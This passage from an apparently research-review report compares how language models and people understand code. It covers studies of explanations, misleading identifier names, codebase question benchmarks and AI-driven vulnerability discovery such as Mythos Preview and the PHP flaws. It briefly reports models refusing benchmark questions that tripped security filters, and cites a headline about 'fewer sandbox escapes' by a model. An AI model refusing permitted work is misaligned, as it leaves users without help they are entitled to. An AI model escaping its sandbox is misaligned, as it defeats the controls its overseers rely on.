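Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) report in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* that models' understanding of code matches professional developers' most closely and undergraduates' least closely. Their human data come from an earlier study in which 63 students and professionals made 444 assessments of Java code. The researchers counted a snippet as understood if the reader correctly answered at least half of the questions about it.

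The researchers judged the models partly by the same questions and partly by summaries. In one test, each model summarised a snippet many times, and the researchers counted the snippet as understood if the summaries were close enough to a stronger model's summary. They then compared the snippets the models understood with those each group of people understood. For GPT-4o, agreement was 59.2% with undergraduates and 86.4% with professionals.

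These figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the snippets the model was counted as understanding that people also understood. Recall is the share of the snippets people understood that the model was also counted as understanding. In this test, GPT-4o was counted as understanding every snippet, so its recall was 100% and its precision was the share that people understood. That share works out at about 76% for professionals, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.76 / 1.76 = 86%, and about 42% for undergraduates, which gives 59%. The score is higher for professionals because they understood more of the code, not because GPT-4o struggled with the same snippets as they did.

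AUROC is a fairer test because marking everything as understood scores 0.5. Across all readers, most models scored close to that. For professionals alone, the best results were 0.74 for Qwen2.5-14B in one test, and 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o in another. But each of these is the highest score across many possible cut-offs, which inflates it. What confuses professionals may be weakly linked to what confuses these models, which are now several generations old.

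People said they understood the code in 69.5% of the assessments but passed the questions in only 50.2%. A reviewer's feeling that code is easy is therefore an unreliable guide even to the reviewer's own understanding.

### Predicting people's answers

Lehmen and colleagues ask whether a model can predict people's answers, including their mistakes. They tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments, none of them about programming. They tested it on data from nine earlier studies of how people read code, with about 700 participants. For each question, the model received the code and the person's previous answers, and assigned a probability to the person's next answer.

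Centaur predicted people's answers slightly better than the original Llama. It typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 20%, compared with about 16% for Llama. These figures come from the average negative logarithm of that probability, which was 1.63 for Centaur and 1.85 for Llama (lower is better). Just over half of the answers were ratings of how readable some code was, so the average is less informative about whether people understood it.

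Three of the nine studies dealt with atoms of confusion. Centaur was clearly better than Llama on the largest, no different on the second and slightly worse on the third. In all three, Llama made better use of the code itself. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that confusing patterns may involve kinds of thinking that are rare in Centaur's training data.

This work is not evidence about whether models fail where people do, because Centaur's task was to imitate people rather than to answer correctly. The base model dates from 2024, and a newer one might do better. If such predictions became accurate, a developer could compare them with predictions of a model's own errors to look for code that people find easy and the model gets wrong.

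### How far the findings conflict

| Study | Evidence about people | Evidence about models | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelsalam and colleagues | Brain response | Perplexity | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and five smaller models |
| van de Wetering and colleagues | Patterns known to mislead | Errors in outputs and explanations | GPT-5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3.5 |
| Mächtle and colleagues | Complexity formulas | Errors in judging outputs | GPT-OSS 120B and four weaker models |
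| Borg and colleagues | A code-quality score | Programs broken while tidying | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five mid-sized models |
| Rong and colleagues | Answers to questions | Answers and summaries | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and six small open models |
| Lehmen and colleagues | Answers and ratings | Predictions of those answers | Centaur, Llama 3.1 70B |

The brain study and the complexity study can both be right. `int R = 3 + V1++;` and its plain version contain no decisions, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 1. Cyclomatic complexity therefore cannot detect the confusion that showed up in the electrode readings and the perplexity figures.

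The most direct evidence would come from giving people and models the same code and comparing their mistakes. Rong and colleagues could do this only with old models. Le and colleagues found some overlap between students and small reasoning models, but didn't test professional programmers. Nobody has compared professionals with the strongest current models in this way.

For now, a reviewer has little reason to trust code just because it looks simple. The main loop of `abc310_e` has only two decisions and no strange notation, but predicting its output can require following 1,002 steps. Models make many more mistakes on long runs, and you can't tell from how a program looks how long it will run.

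## Are models' explanations of code better than people's?

In 2022, first-year students rated GPT-3's explanations of simple functions slightly higher than their classmates'. Experts accept most of what recent models write about code, but few studies compare models' explanations with professionals' explanations of the same code. When a name in the code is misleading, models can still describe what it suggests instead of what the code does. The best coding agents give complete answers to about 60% of hard questions about large projects.

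### What makes a good explanation

A good explanation is true of the code, helps its reader, and covers the code's purpose as well as its steps. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others, as three explanations of the faulty `count_evens` function show:

| Explanation | True of the code? | Gives the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| "Counts the even numbers from 1 to n." | No, wrong for odd n | Yes |
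| "Starts `count` at 0, goes through the numbers from 0 to n − 1, adds 1 for each that divides evenly by 2, and returns `count`." | Yes | No |
| "Should count the even numbers from 1 to n, but counts from 0 to n − 1, so the result is one too high when n is odd." | Yes | Yes |

Which one helps most depends on the reader. A beginner may learn more from the second, while someone repairing the function needs the third.

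The easiest way to grade an explanation is to compare its wording with the developer's own comment on the code. The usual measure, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words the two texts share. The first explanation above would get a perfect score because it copies the comment, while a true explanation in different words would score badly. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) notes that automatic measures like this have only a weak to moderate correlation with human ratings.

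People can agree quite well on whether a summary is adequate. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), nine judges with master's degrees in computing rated 1,163 summaries, some written by developers and some by models, with three judges for each summary. Their agreement on how well the summaries covered the code's content was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Many studies now use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the human ratings was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, and the smaller models' agreement was close to zero. A model may also favour its own output, a risk that *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* found in its own method.

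In the round-trip test, a second reader, who may be a person or a model, writes a program from the explanation alone. The tester then runs the original and the rebuilt program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Given the first explanation above, a careful reader would write a correct count, and the test would expose the mistake at n = 5 but not at n = 4. The second explanation would pass on every input even though it doesn't give the program's purpose. An explanation can also fail because the second reader made an error, and a skilled reader can rebuild a familiar program from a vague explanation by filling in the gaps.

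It is harder to measure whether an explanation helps. Most studies ask readers for their opinion, but a better test is whether readers do a task more accurately with the explanation than without it. Grading how well an explanation conveys the code's purpose requires information from outside the code, such as the developer's intentions. It also requires judging how far the explanation goes beyond listing steps, which is difficult for models. In *Examining Students' Code Comprehension with LLMs in Block- and Text-Based Programming* (Zhang, Earle-Randell and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4o graded how well 27 high-school students understood code, and their grades matched human ones only modestly.

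### Students against GPT-3

Early models often explained code wrongly. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites one of the first evaluations, in which 67.2% of the explanations by OpenAI's Codex were correct.

*Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison with people. About 1,000 students on a first programming course at the University of Auckland explained three short C functions. Two weeks later, 954 students each rated four explanations from a pool of 54, half written by students and half by GPT-3. On a five-point scale, GPT-3's explanations averaged 4.12 for being easy to understand and the students' averaged 3.75. For accuracy, the averages were 4.00 and 3.78. A random rating of a GPT-3 explanation would be higher than a random rating of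 a student explanation about 60% of the time for ease of understanding and 56% for accuracy, counting a tie as half.

Part of this lead may come from how the researchers chose the students' explanations. For each function, they took three from the shortest tenth, three from the longest tenth and three from the rest, so two-thirds of the sample came from only a fifth of the students' explanations. They did not select GPT-3's explanations by length. Raters disliked very short explanations, so oversampling them probably lowered the students' average. For the function that finds the largest value in a list, the best student explanation and the best GPT-3 explanation got the same scores, 4.2 for ease and 4.5 for accuracy. The worst student explanation scored well below GPT-3's worst.

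The accuracy ratings also seem to measure detail as much as truth. The worst student explanation, "to find the largest value within the array", was correct but scored only 3.3 for accuracy. Students said they liked line-by-line explanations, whereas teachers usually give higher marks to a short statement of purpose. The paper doesn't mention whether students knew that some explanations came from a model. All of GPT-3's explanations began with "This code snippet" or "The purpose of this code snippet", so an attentive student could have told them apart.

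The functions were simple and correct, and had names such as `CountZeros` that describe their purpose. The study therefore shows that GPT-3 could write better example explanations for beginners than many beginners could. It provides little evidence about professionals' explanations or difficult code.

### Experts and professional developers

*Evaluating Logical Structure in Computer Programs Using LLMs* (Tamang, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and human experts divide a program into logical steps, which are parts that each do one job, like the blocks in the Block Model. The researchers matched the models' descriptions of the steps with the experts' and found that the texts were at most 64.4% similar.

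The 64.4% measures how similar the models' descriptions are to the experts', not how many steps the models got right. Two correct descriptions of the same code can differ. One expert might describe `count_evens` in a single step, "count the even numbers in a range", and another in three: start at zero, check each number, return the count. To tell whether 64.4% is low, we would need to know how similar two experts' descriptions are.

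In industry, experts find most model-written summaries acceptable. *Precision in Practice* (2026) describes a tool that drafts documentation for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. Documentation experts judged that 37.8% of the drafts fully met expectations, 48.3% were generally acceptable and 14.0% were unacceptable. The researchers conclude that more than 85% were comparable to expert writing. But the experts judged only the tool's drafts, so the study can't show how many human drafts they would have rejected. *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025) also lacks a human comparison. More than 80% of developers' responses in that study agreed that models had correctly explained why automated builds failed.

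*Context Matters* (2026) directly compares code comments written by developers and by models. A judge, apparently a language model, ranked each developer's comment against two model-written ones for the same code. The models' comments were about six times as long as the developers', but longer developer comments won more often than shorter ones. In one winning comment, a developer noted that a function that positions labels does nothing when both possible positions are equally free, which neither model mentioned. Developers often write short comments because they are leaving notes for colleagues, so a ranking that favors informative comments may underrate how well they understand the code.

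A true explanation can still be unhelpful. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers each saw ten functions. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that checks the function's result and raises an error if the check fails. The programmers had to decide whether the assertion was right for the function. Some assertions came with a model-written explanation, which could be exact, too strict, too loose or wrong.

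The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Explanations made no overall difference. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than exact ones, and programmers who saw poor explanations were more confident than those who saw none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). Even an exact explanation only describes the check, and the reader still has to work out whether it is the right one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the explanations, so human ones might have been no more useful.

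### Do models read the code or the names?

A function's name can contradict its code:

```python
def sort_ascending(values):
    values = list(values)
    for i in range(len(values)):
        for j in range(len(values) - 1 - i):
            if values[j] < values[j + 1]:
                values[j], values[j + 1] = values[j + 1], values[j]
    return values
```

The function repeatedly compares neighbouring values and swaps them if the first is smaller, so it sorts in descending order. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 3, 2, 1. A model that relies on the function's name will say that it sorts in ascending order. Reading the comparison would lead it to describe descending order instead, and ideally to point out the conflict. It isn't possible to tell from the code whether the name or the `<` is the mistake.

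To find out how much models depend on names, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, removed or changed parts of Python functions and had models summarise what was left. The table shows the BLEU scores of two of their models, out of 100:

| What the model saw | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | 19.2 | 22.4 |
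| Function name scrambled | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Name taken from another function | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Keywords, operators and punctuation removed | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| Only the function's name and inputs | 11.9 | 18.2 |

Llama 2 kept about four-fifths of its score when given only the name and inputs. In LeadDev's *AI models can’t understand code. Does that matter?* (2024), Hockenmaier, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, says such models don't really understand the code's underlying logic.

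The scores don't fully support that. Both models' scores fell more when the logic was removed than when the name was wrong, so the models were using the logic to some extent. BLEU also exaggerates the importance of names because developers' comments often repeat words from the function's name. A model can therefore score well by copying the name, and a correct summary in other words loses points.

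A newer experiment avoids this problem by giving models a choice. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, showed models a function and two descriptions, one of them correct. In the misleading version, the function's names came from an unrelated function, and the wrong description was of that other function. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%:

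| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var0` | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the four models did almost equally well with the original names and with placeholders. They could therefore often recognise the function without its own names, though the names of outside functions it used were still visible. Misleading names made them choose wrongly about a quarter of the time, so they gave too much weight to names that contradicted what the code did.

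The effect of misleading names depends on the task. Shen and colleagues found that a misleading name made no clear difference when the answer was a variable's type and the surrounding code determined it. When Macke and Doyle had GPT-4 write tests for code whose variables and functions had animal names, the share of correct tests fell only from 78.5% to 76.6%.

None of the models in the table has a reasoning mode, and there is less evidence about models that do. Le and colleagues found that misleading names led small reasoning models to make more mistakes with high confidence. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, kept wrong but plausible names when it rewrote obfuscated code in readable form. Keeping a wrong name doesn't prove that the model misread the code, but it can mislead the next reader. The weakness therefore persists,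 but these studies don't show how often it makes the strongest current models explain code incorrectly.

People rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading clues gave programmers a false first impression of code. Without meaningful names, part of the code's purpose may be impossible to recover. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), a model that had summarised a program's purpose gave only a line-by-line account once the names were removed. A person who had never seen the program might do the same.

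### Questions about whole codebases

Developers more often need to understand a large project than a single function. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 500 questions that developers had asked on the public discussion pages of 50 projects, which average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code. Each model worked as an agent that could search the files. A judge model graded its answers against checklists based on the answers accepted by each project's community, with nine points for facts and one for clarity.

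GPT-5.2 earned the most points, 62.7%, and answered 26.0% of the questions perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 62.1% of the points and answered slightly more of the questions perfectly, 27.5%. Yang and colleagues point out that models' answers are clearer than they are correct: GPT-5.2 earned 84.7% of the points for clarity but 60.3% of those for facts. This comparison is uneven, because an answer lost the clarity point only if it was incoherent or contained severe fabrications, while the factual points required specific details. Agents also often proposed changes to the code when the developer only needed an explanation or a different setting.

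Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, set harder questions, many of which require running the software. Professional engineers wrote the 124 questions about 11 projects, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion on a list. One question is about SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, and asks why replies sometimes reach the wrong user. A complete answer has three parts:

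- The database lets two contacts share a reply address, and the program picks whichever it finds first.
- Several replies to the same address can therefore go to different users.
- If no contact matches, the message takes another route, which the answer must describe.

GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same address and sent four test replies, which confirmed the first two parts. Its answer failed because it never tested the third, but would have been enough for a developer who only wanted to know the cause.

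The best score on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* was 40.8% in May 2026. On the current leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has 63.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 has 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra has 59.1%. These scores are too close to rank because each has a margin of error of about five points. Some other scores are low partly because models refused questions that triggered their security filters. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.0% with its refusals counted as failures.

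This strict scoring, like the all-or-nothing scoring of output predictions, doesn't show how much of each answer is right. With about 12 criteria per question, an agent that randomly missed 4% of the criteria would score about 61%.

Neither benchmark has a human baseline. *RepoProbe* takes its checklist from the accepted human answer, so that answer would score close to 100%. In *SWE Atlas*, the engineers who wrote the questions also supplied answers that pass, but they had studied the project first and helped choose the criteria. A fair baseline would need professionals who had not seen the questions. Some should already know the project, because familiarity could matter more than general skill.

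Models may have an unfair advantage on well-known projects. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested two models on 1,318 developer questions about 134 Java projects and found that both did worse on questions not in their training data. *RepoProbe* reduces this problem by using only projects created since the start of 2024, though newer models may have seen those too.

### What the code does not record

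*RepoProbe* leaves out any question that can't be answered from the project's code and the question itself. This makes the grading fairer but also removes questions on which the original developers have the greatest advantage. For example, the SimpleLogin code shows that two contacts can share a reply address. It may not show whether the developers allowed this for a reason, such as keeping old data usable, or forgot to forbid it. A model can suggest a plausible reason, but only a record of the decision or someone who was involved can confirm it.

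Some of these reasons are written down outside the code, in design documents, old discussions or notes on past changes. An agent that can read these records may find the reason faster than a new employee would. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) separates 100 questions that depend on documentation from 528 that test what a model gets from the code alone. If nobody wrote the reason down, someone has to ask the person who made the decision. Asking may not help if a model wrote the code, since all 33 participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) said they generally understand such code less well than their own.

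## Can models find faults that expert programmers missed?

In 2026 language models found serious faults in widely used software, including some that had survived expert review and heavy testing for more than a decade. The oldest was 27 years old. Models can therefore understand some code that experts misjudged. There seems to be no published trial in which models and experts examined the same code with the same amount of effort, so it is unclear whether models find more faults than experts.

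### Why an old fault is strong evidence

Most human baselines in the earlier sections come from students who had a few minutes per question. Old faults in important software set a higher standard, because they were missed by experienced programmers who wrote, reviewed or audited the code. Those programmers could run the code and had years to look.

Contamination is also less of a worry, because a model can't have memorised a fault that nobody knew about. This is why Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested their model mainly on undiscovered faults.

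Some faults are also easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory it should be using. Standard tools detect these errors while the program runs, so a model can support its report with an input that triggers one. Success with memory errors is weaker evidence that models can find faults like the one in `count_evens`, which never causes a crash and can be recognised only by a reader who knows what the programmer wanted.

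Still, although the fault was in the codebase for sixteen years, nobody recorded how long experts looked at those lines or whether they were looking for this kind of fault. An old fault is also, by definition, one that people missed. Experts found and repaired many others in the same years, and the model might have missed some of those.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could secure their own software. When the programme launched, Anthropic (2026) said that AI models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could use.

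Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.2, in November and reports that it is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

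The 27-year-old fault was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A 16-year-old fault was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Carlini and colleagues say that many of the vulnerabilities they found were ten or twenty years old.

The FFmpeg fault arose because the program used one number to mean "nothing here", and a real item could end up with the same number. A cloakroom would have a similar problem if it kept a list of the ticket for each hook and wrote 99 for an empty hook. If the ticket numbers had no upper limit, a busy enough night would produce a real ticket 99, and the attendant would treat empty hooks as that guest's.

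Each part of such a program looks reasonable alone. To see the fault, a reader has to know which number is the marker, notice that a real value can equal it, and work out what the program does when that happens. In the Block Model, these are relations between blocks, which the reader has to consider as the program runs. Carlini and colleagues trace FFmpeg's marker to 2003, when it was harmless. A 2010 reorganisation of the code made it a vulnerability. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to connect that change with a choice made seven years earlier.

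The OpenBSD fault also combined two mistakes. The first, a missing check, was normally harmless. The second mattered only in a situation that looked impossible, but the model worked out that the missing check made that situation possible.

### How many of the reports were right?

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By late May the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 493 real vulnerabilities were less serious than the model had estimated. Experts had agreed with the model more often in an earlier check of 198 reports, giving exactly the same severity rating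 in 89% of cases.

Those are not verdicts from maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75, but it gave no figure for how many they had confirmed. Results from individual organisations vary widely:

| Who judged the reports | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security firms and Anthropic, by May | 1,752 reports on open-source projects | 90.6% real, 62.4% high or critical |
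| Cloudflare, by May | Reports on its own systems | 2,000 bugs, with a false-alarm rate it considers better than human testers' |
| curl's maintainers, by June | Five reports | One low-severity vulnerability, four false alarms |
| curl's maintainers, by November | 34 reports from a later Anthropic scanner | Six low-severity vulnerabilities, 19 rejected, nine undecided |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the June figures for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the November figures. If curl's maintainers decide that a reported fault is not a vulnerability, it may still be an ordinary bug.

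Some of the variation may come from the code rather than the model. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound pieces of code. In a project with 10,000 pieces, 400 of them faulty, 320 of its reports are correct and 96 are false, so 77% are correct. If earlier audits have left only five faults, the same reviewer makes four correct reports and about 100 false ones, so only 4% are correct. curl is among the most heavily audited projects in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

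VulnCheck, a security company, is much more critical of the project. By November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes. It also listed 419 withdrawn findings and more than 1,600 duplicates. VulnCheck argues that the withdrawals and duplicates raise doubts about Anthropic's current claim that 94.2% of checked findings are real.

The withdrawn findings may justify some doubt, though they are only about 1% of the total. A duplicate usually means that somebody else found the same fault, which makes it more likely to be real. But it also suggests that other people or tools could have found it without Mythos Preview. The small number of fixes is poor evidence either way because, according to Anthropic, maintainers are overloaded and some have asked it to send reports more slowly.

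False reports take up the time of the same few people who handle real ones. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of PHP's small security team reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. If that takes an hour, 100 false reports take up 100 hours of the team's time, however little it cost to run the model.

### Was Mythos Preview much better than earlier models?

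Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting known vulnerabilities, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities was unclear.

In April, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they reported 262% more than that baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same faults with the same budget. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than the AI tools previously used on curl.

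Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the faults that Anthropic used as examples. But recognising a fault can be much easier than discovering it. A model shown only the faulty part of a program doesn't have to search thousands of files for it, and a model that calls all code faulty will flag every real fault.

Epoch AI questions how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models, not how well models compare with people. It judges that Mythos Preview is perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding faults, and that earlier models were already very good. Mozilla also compared the model with elite researchers, but noted that it had not found any entirely new types of vulnerability. If older models could have found the same faults, there is less evidence of an unusual leap in 2026 but more evidence that models in general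 can find faults that experts miss.

### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team said it found both flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

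People already knew about at least one of these flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces the history of one to an outside audit in 2024. PHP's developers debated for months how to fix it, but each option could have caused new problems, such as breaking other software. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work kept stalling. The important step came in 2026, when reports made the full impact of this known flaw clear.

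The models' contribution is also hard to separate from the experts'. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif said that it had used only generally available models without special tools, but that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. A specialist who knows which parts of a program have caused trouble before can direct a model to them. Separating the two contributions would require a second audit by people with the same knowledge but no model.

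Repairing a fault also requires understanding it. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities in November, and that the problems included an incomplete fix from October.

### Bugs behind incidents at Anthropic

The evidence so far is about security, but Anthropic has also tested automated review on more ordinary bugs. Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test that found this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before they reached users.

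All of these bugs had got past Anthropic's engineers, who specialize in this kind of system, so the test is good evidence that the model catches some mistakes that skilled people miss. It doesn't show whether the model or the engineers catch more. Suppose a team makes 100 bugs, and its own checks catch 91. The other nine cause incidents, and the automated reviewer catches three of them. If the reviewer did equally well on the first 91, it would catch about 33 of the 100, far fewer than the team. It may do much better on those 91, since they could be easier, but we can't find out from a sample made up only of bugs the team missed.

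Anthropic's account gives no false-alarm rate. To prevent an incident, an engineer would also have had to believe the warning and act on it.

### Do models see deeper or only look longer?

A model may find an old fault because it understands the code better than people do, or because it reads much more code than they would. The way Carlini and colleagues ran their search suggests that both matter.

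The researchers gave a coding agent a program, its source code, and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, identified possible faults, ran the program to test them, and then either wrote a report or concluded there was no fault. The researchers started many such agents, each on a different file, beginning with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain faults. Another agent then checked whether each reported fault was real and important.

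About a thousand runs of this search on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old fault. The run that found that fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Repetition can make up for a low success rate. If each run has the same independent chance p of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is:

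1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a fault on each run, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in a thousand runs. At 1 in 100,000 per run, that falls to 1%. These figures assume identical runs, but real runs differ because each agent starts from a different file. Many runs can therefore uncover a fault that the model misses on almost every attempt, provided the model can also tell the correct report from the wrong ones. Memory errors suit this approach because a tool can confirm them.

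But looking longer is not enough. For years security researchers tested FFmpeg by fuzzing, feeding the program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. They could try far more inputs this way than a person or a model could think through, but fuzzing involves no understanding of the code, and it missed the 16-year-old fault. To find the fault, at least one run of Mythos Preview had to connect the marker, the counter and the comparison between them.

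Most programmers would probably understand that connection if somebody showed them the three pieces together. The model's advantage may therefore be partly that it can examine thousands of unpromising places with the same care. Something similar happens in scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several noted that the AI had opened the code behind a paper, which they said human reviewers would not do. One said that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were basically wrong. Some of the experts hadn't checked the code themselves, so their praise is stronger evidence that the models examined the code than that the models' criticisms were correct.

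### People and models on the same changes

People and models most often do the same job in code review, but the comparisons so far don't measure which is better at it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, significantly less than the share they adopted from people. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked for tests, tried to understand the change and passed on knowledge.

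Adoption is a poor measure of correctness. Developers may ignore a correct suggestion because the problem is minor, or accept a wrong one because they trust the colleague who made it. The people and agents may also have reviewed different kinds of changes. And the study's data leave out faults that neither side noticed, so we can't calculate what share of the faults either side found.

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) measured mistakes more directly, though it compared models with each other and not with people. It gave three Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) proposed bug fixes to review, including some that looked plausible but were wrong. Of the models' 232 rejections, 27 (12%) were false alarms, meaning the fix was correct by the study's standard.

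However, in 24 of these 27 false alarms, the model had described a real defect. In 18 of those 24, the project's official fix contained the same defect. A test that treats the official fix as the right answer will therefore sometimes mark a model down for reporting a real defect that the project's own developers let through.

The models also identified faults without acting on them. At a high effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong fixes and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the behaviour in question as something the bug report didn't require. A hit rate based only on accepting or rejecting a change would not distinguish these defects from ones the model never identified.

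*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a better test, which is to plant known faults in realistic code changes and compare how many each reviewer finds, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it locates and repairs the faults correctly. The test is meant for AI reviewers, but professional programmers could take it too. It would also need many changes without faults, and judges who don't know whether a person or a model wrote each review. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test should also include real faults that nobody has made public.

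"Equal effort" could mean equal time, equal money, or the same code and number of attempts. With equal time, a developer could run a thousand agents at once, and a human expert would have little chance of covering as much code. With equal money, the result depends on wages. At an assumed $2,000 a day, the money spent on the OpenBSD search would pay for ten days of a specialist's work. If the model and the expert each had one attempt at the same few hundred lines, the model would lose the advantage of reading more code. This last comparison would best test whether models understand code more deeply, but a company deciding how to check its software would care more about the comparison with equal money.

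## How do models do on programming problems too hard for people?

AI systems now beat the best human programmers in contests and have finished programming jobs that would take a person years. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026, an OpenAI system solved five algorithm problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Most such tasks are hard for people because they take too long, and a person with enough time or colleagues could do them. The clearest exception is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which OpenAI published in autumn 2026. Researchers had wondered for decades whether one existed.

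### Grading without an answer key

People cannot write an answer key for a problem they cannot solve, so graders need a verifiable task, one whose result a computer can check.

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The program gives the right output on those inputs, within limits on time and memory | Whether it is right on other inputs |
| Measured speed or score | One program does better than another on the inputs tried | Whether a much better program exists |
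| Comparison with an original program | The two programs behave alike on the inputs tried, or on all inputs if their machine instructions are identical | Whether the original was right, and what it was for |
| Machine-checked proof | A precisely stated property holds in every case that the statement covers | Whether that is the property people need |

Somebody still has to know the right outputs for hidden tests. In a contest this is usually the problem's author, who solved it beforehand with far more time than the contestants get. So people may still be able to solve a problem that no contestant solved.

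Some tasks have no right answer, so programs are scored on how good their answers are. *ALE-Bench*, a set of 40 past AtCoder problems, includes one in which a program picks delivery requests and plans a route that visits each pickup before its drop-off. A shorter route scores higher, though it may still be far from the shortest possible. Because a contestant could tune a program to the inputs used for scoring, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) bases the final ranking on inputs not used for the provisional one. Anthropic also grades its training-code speed test by measurement, and the faster code must still pass correctness checks.

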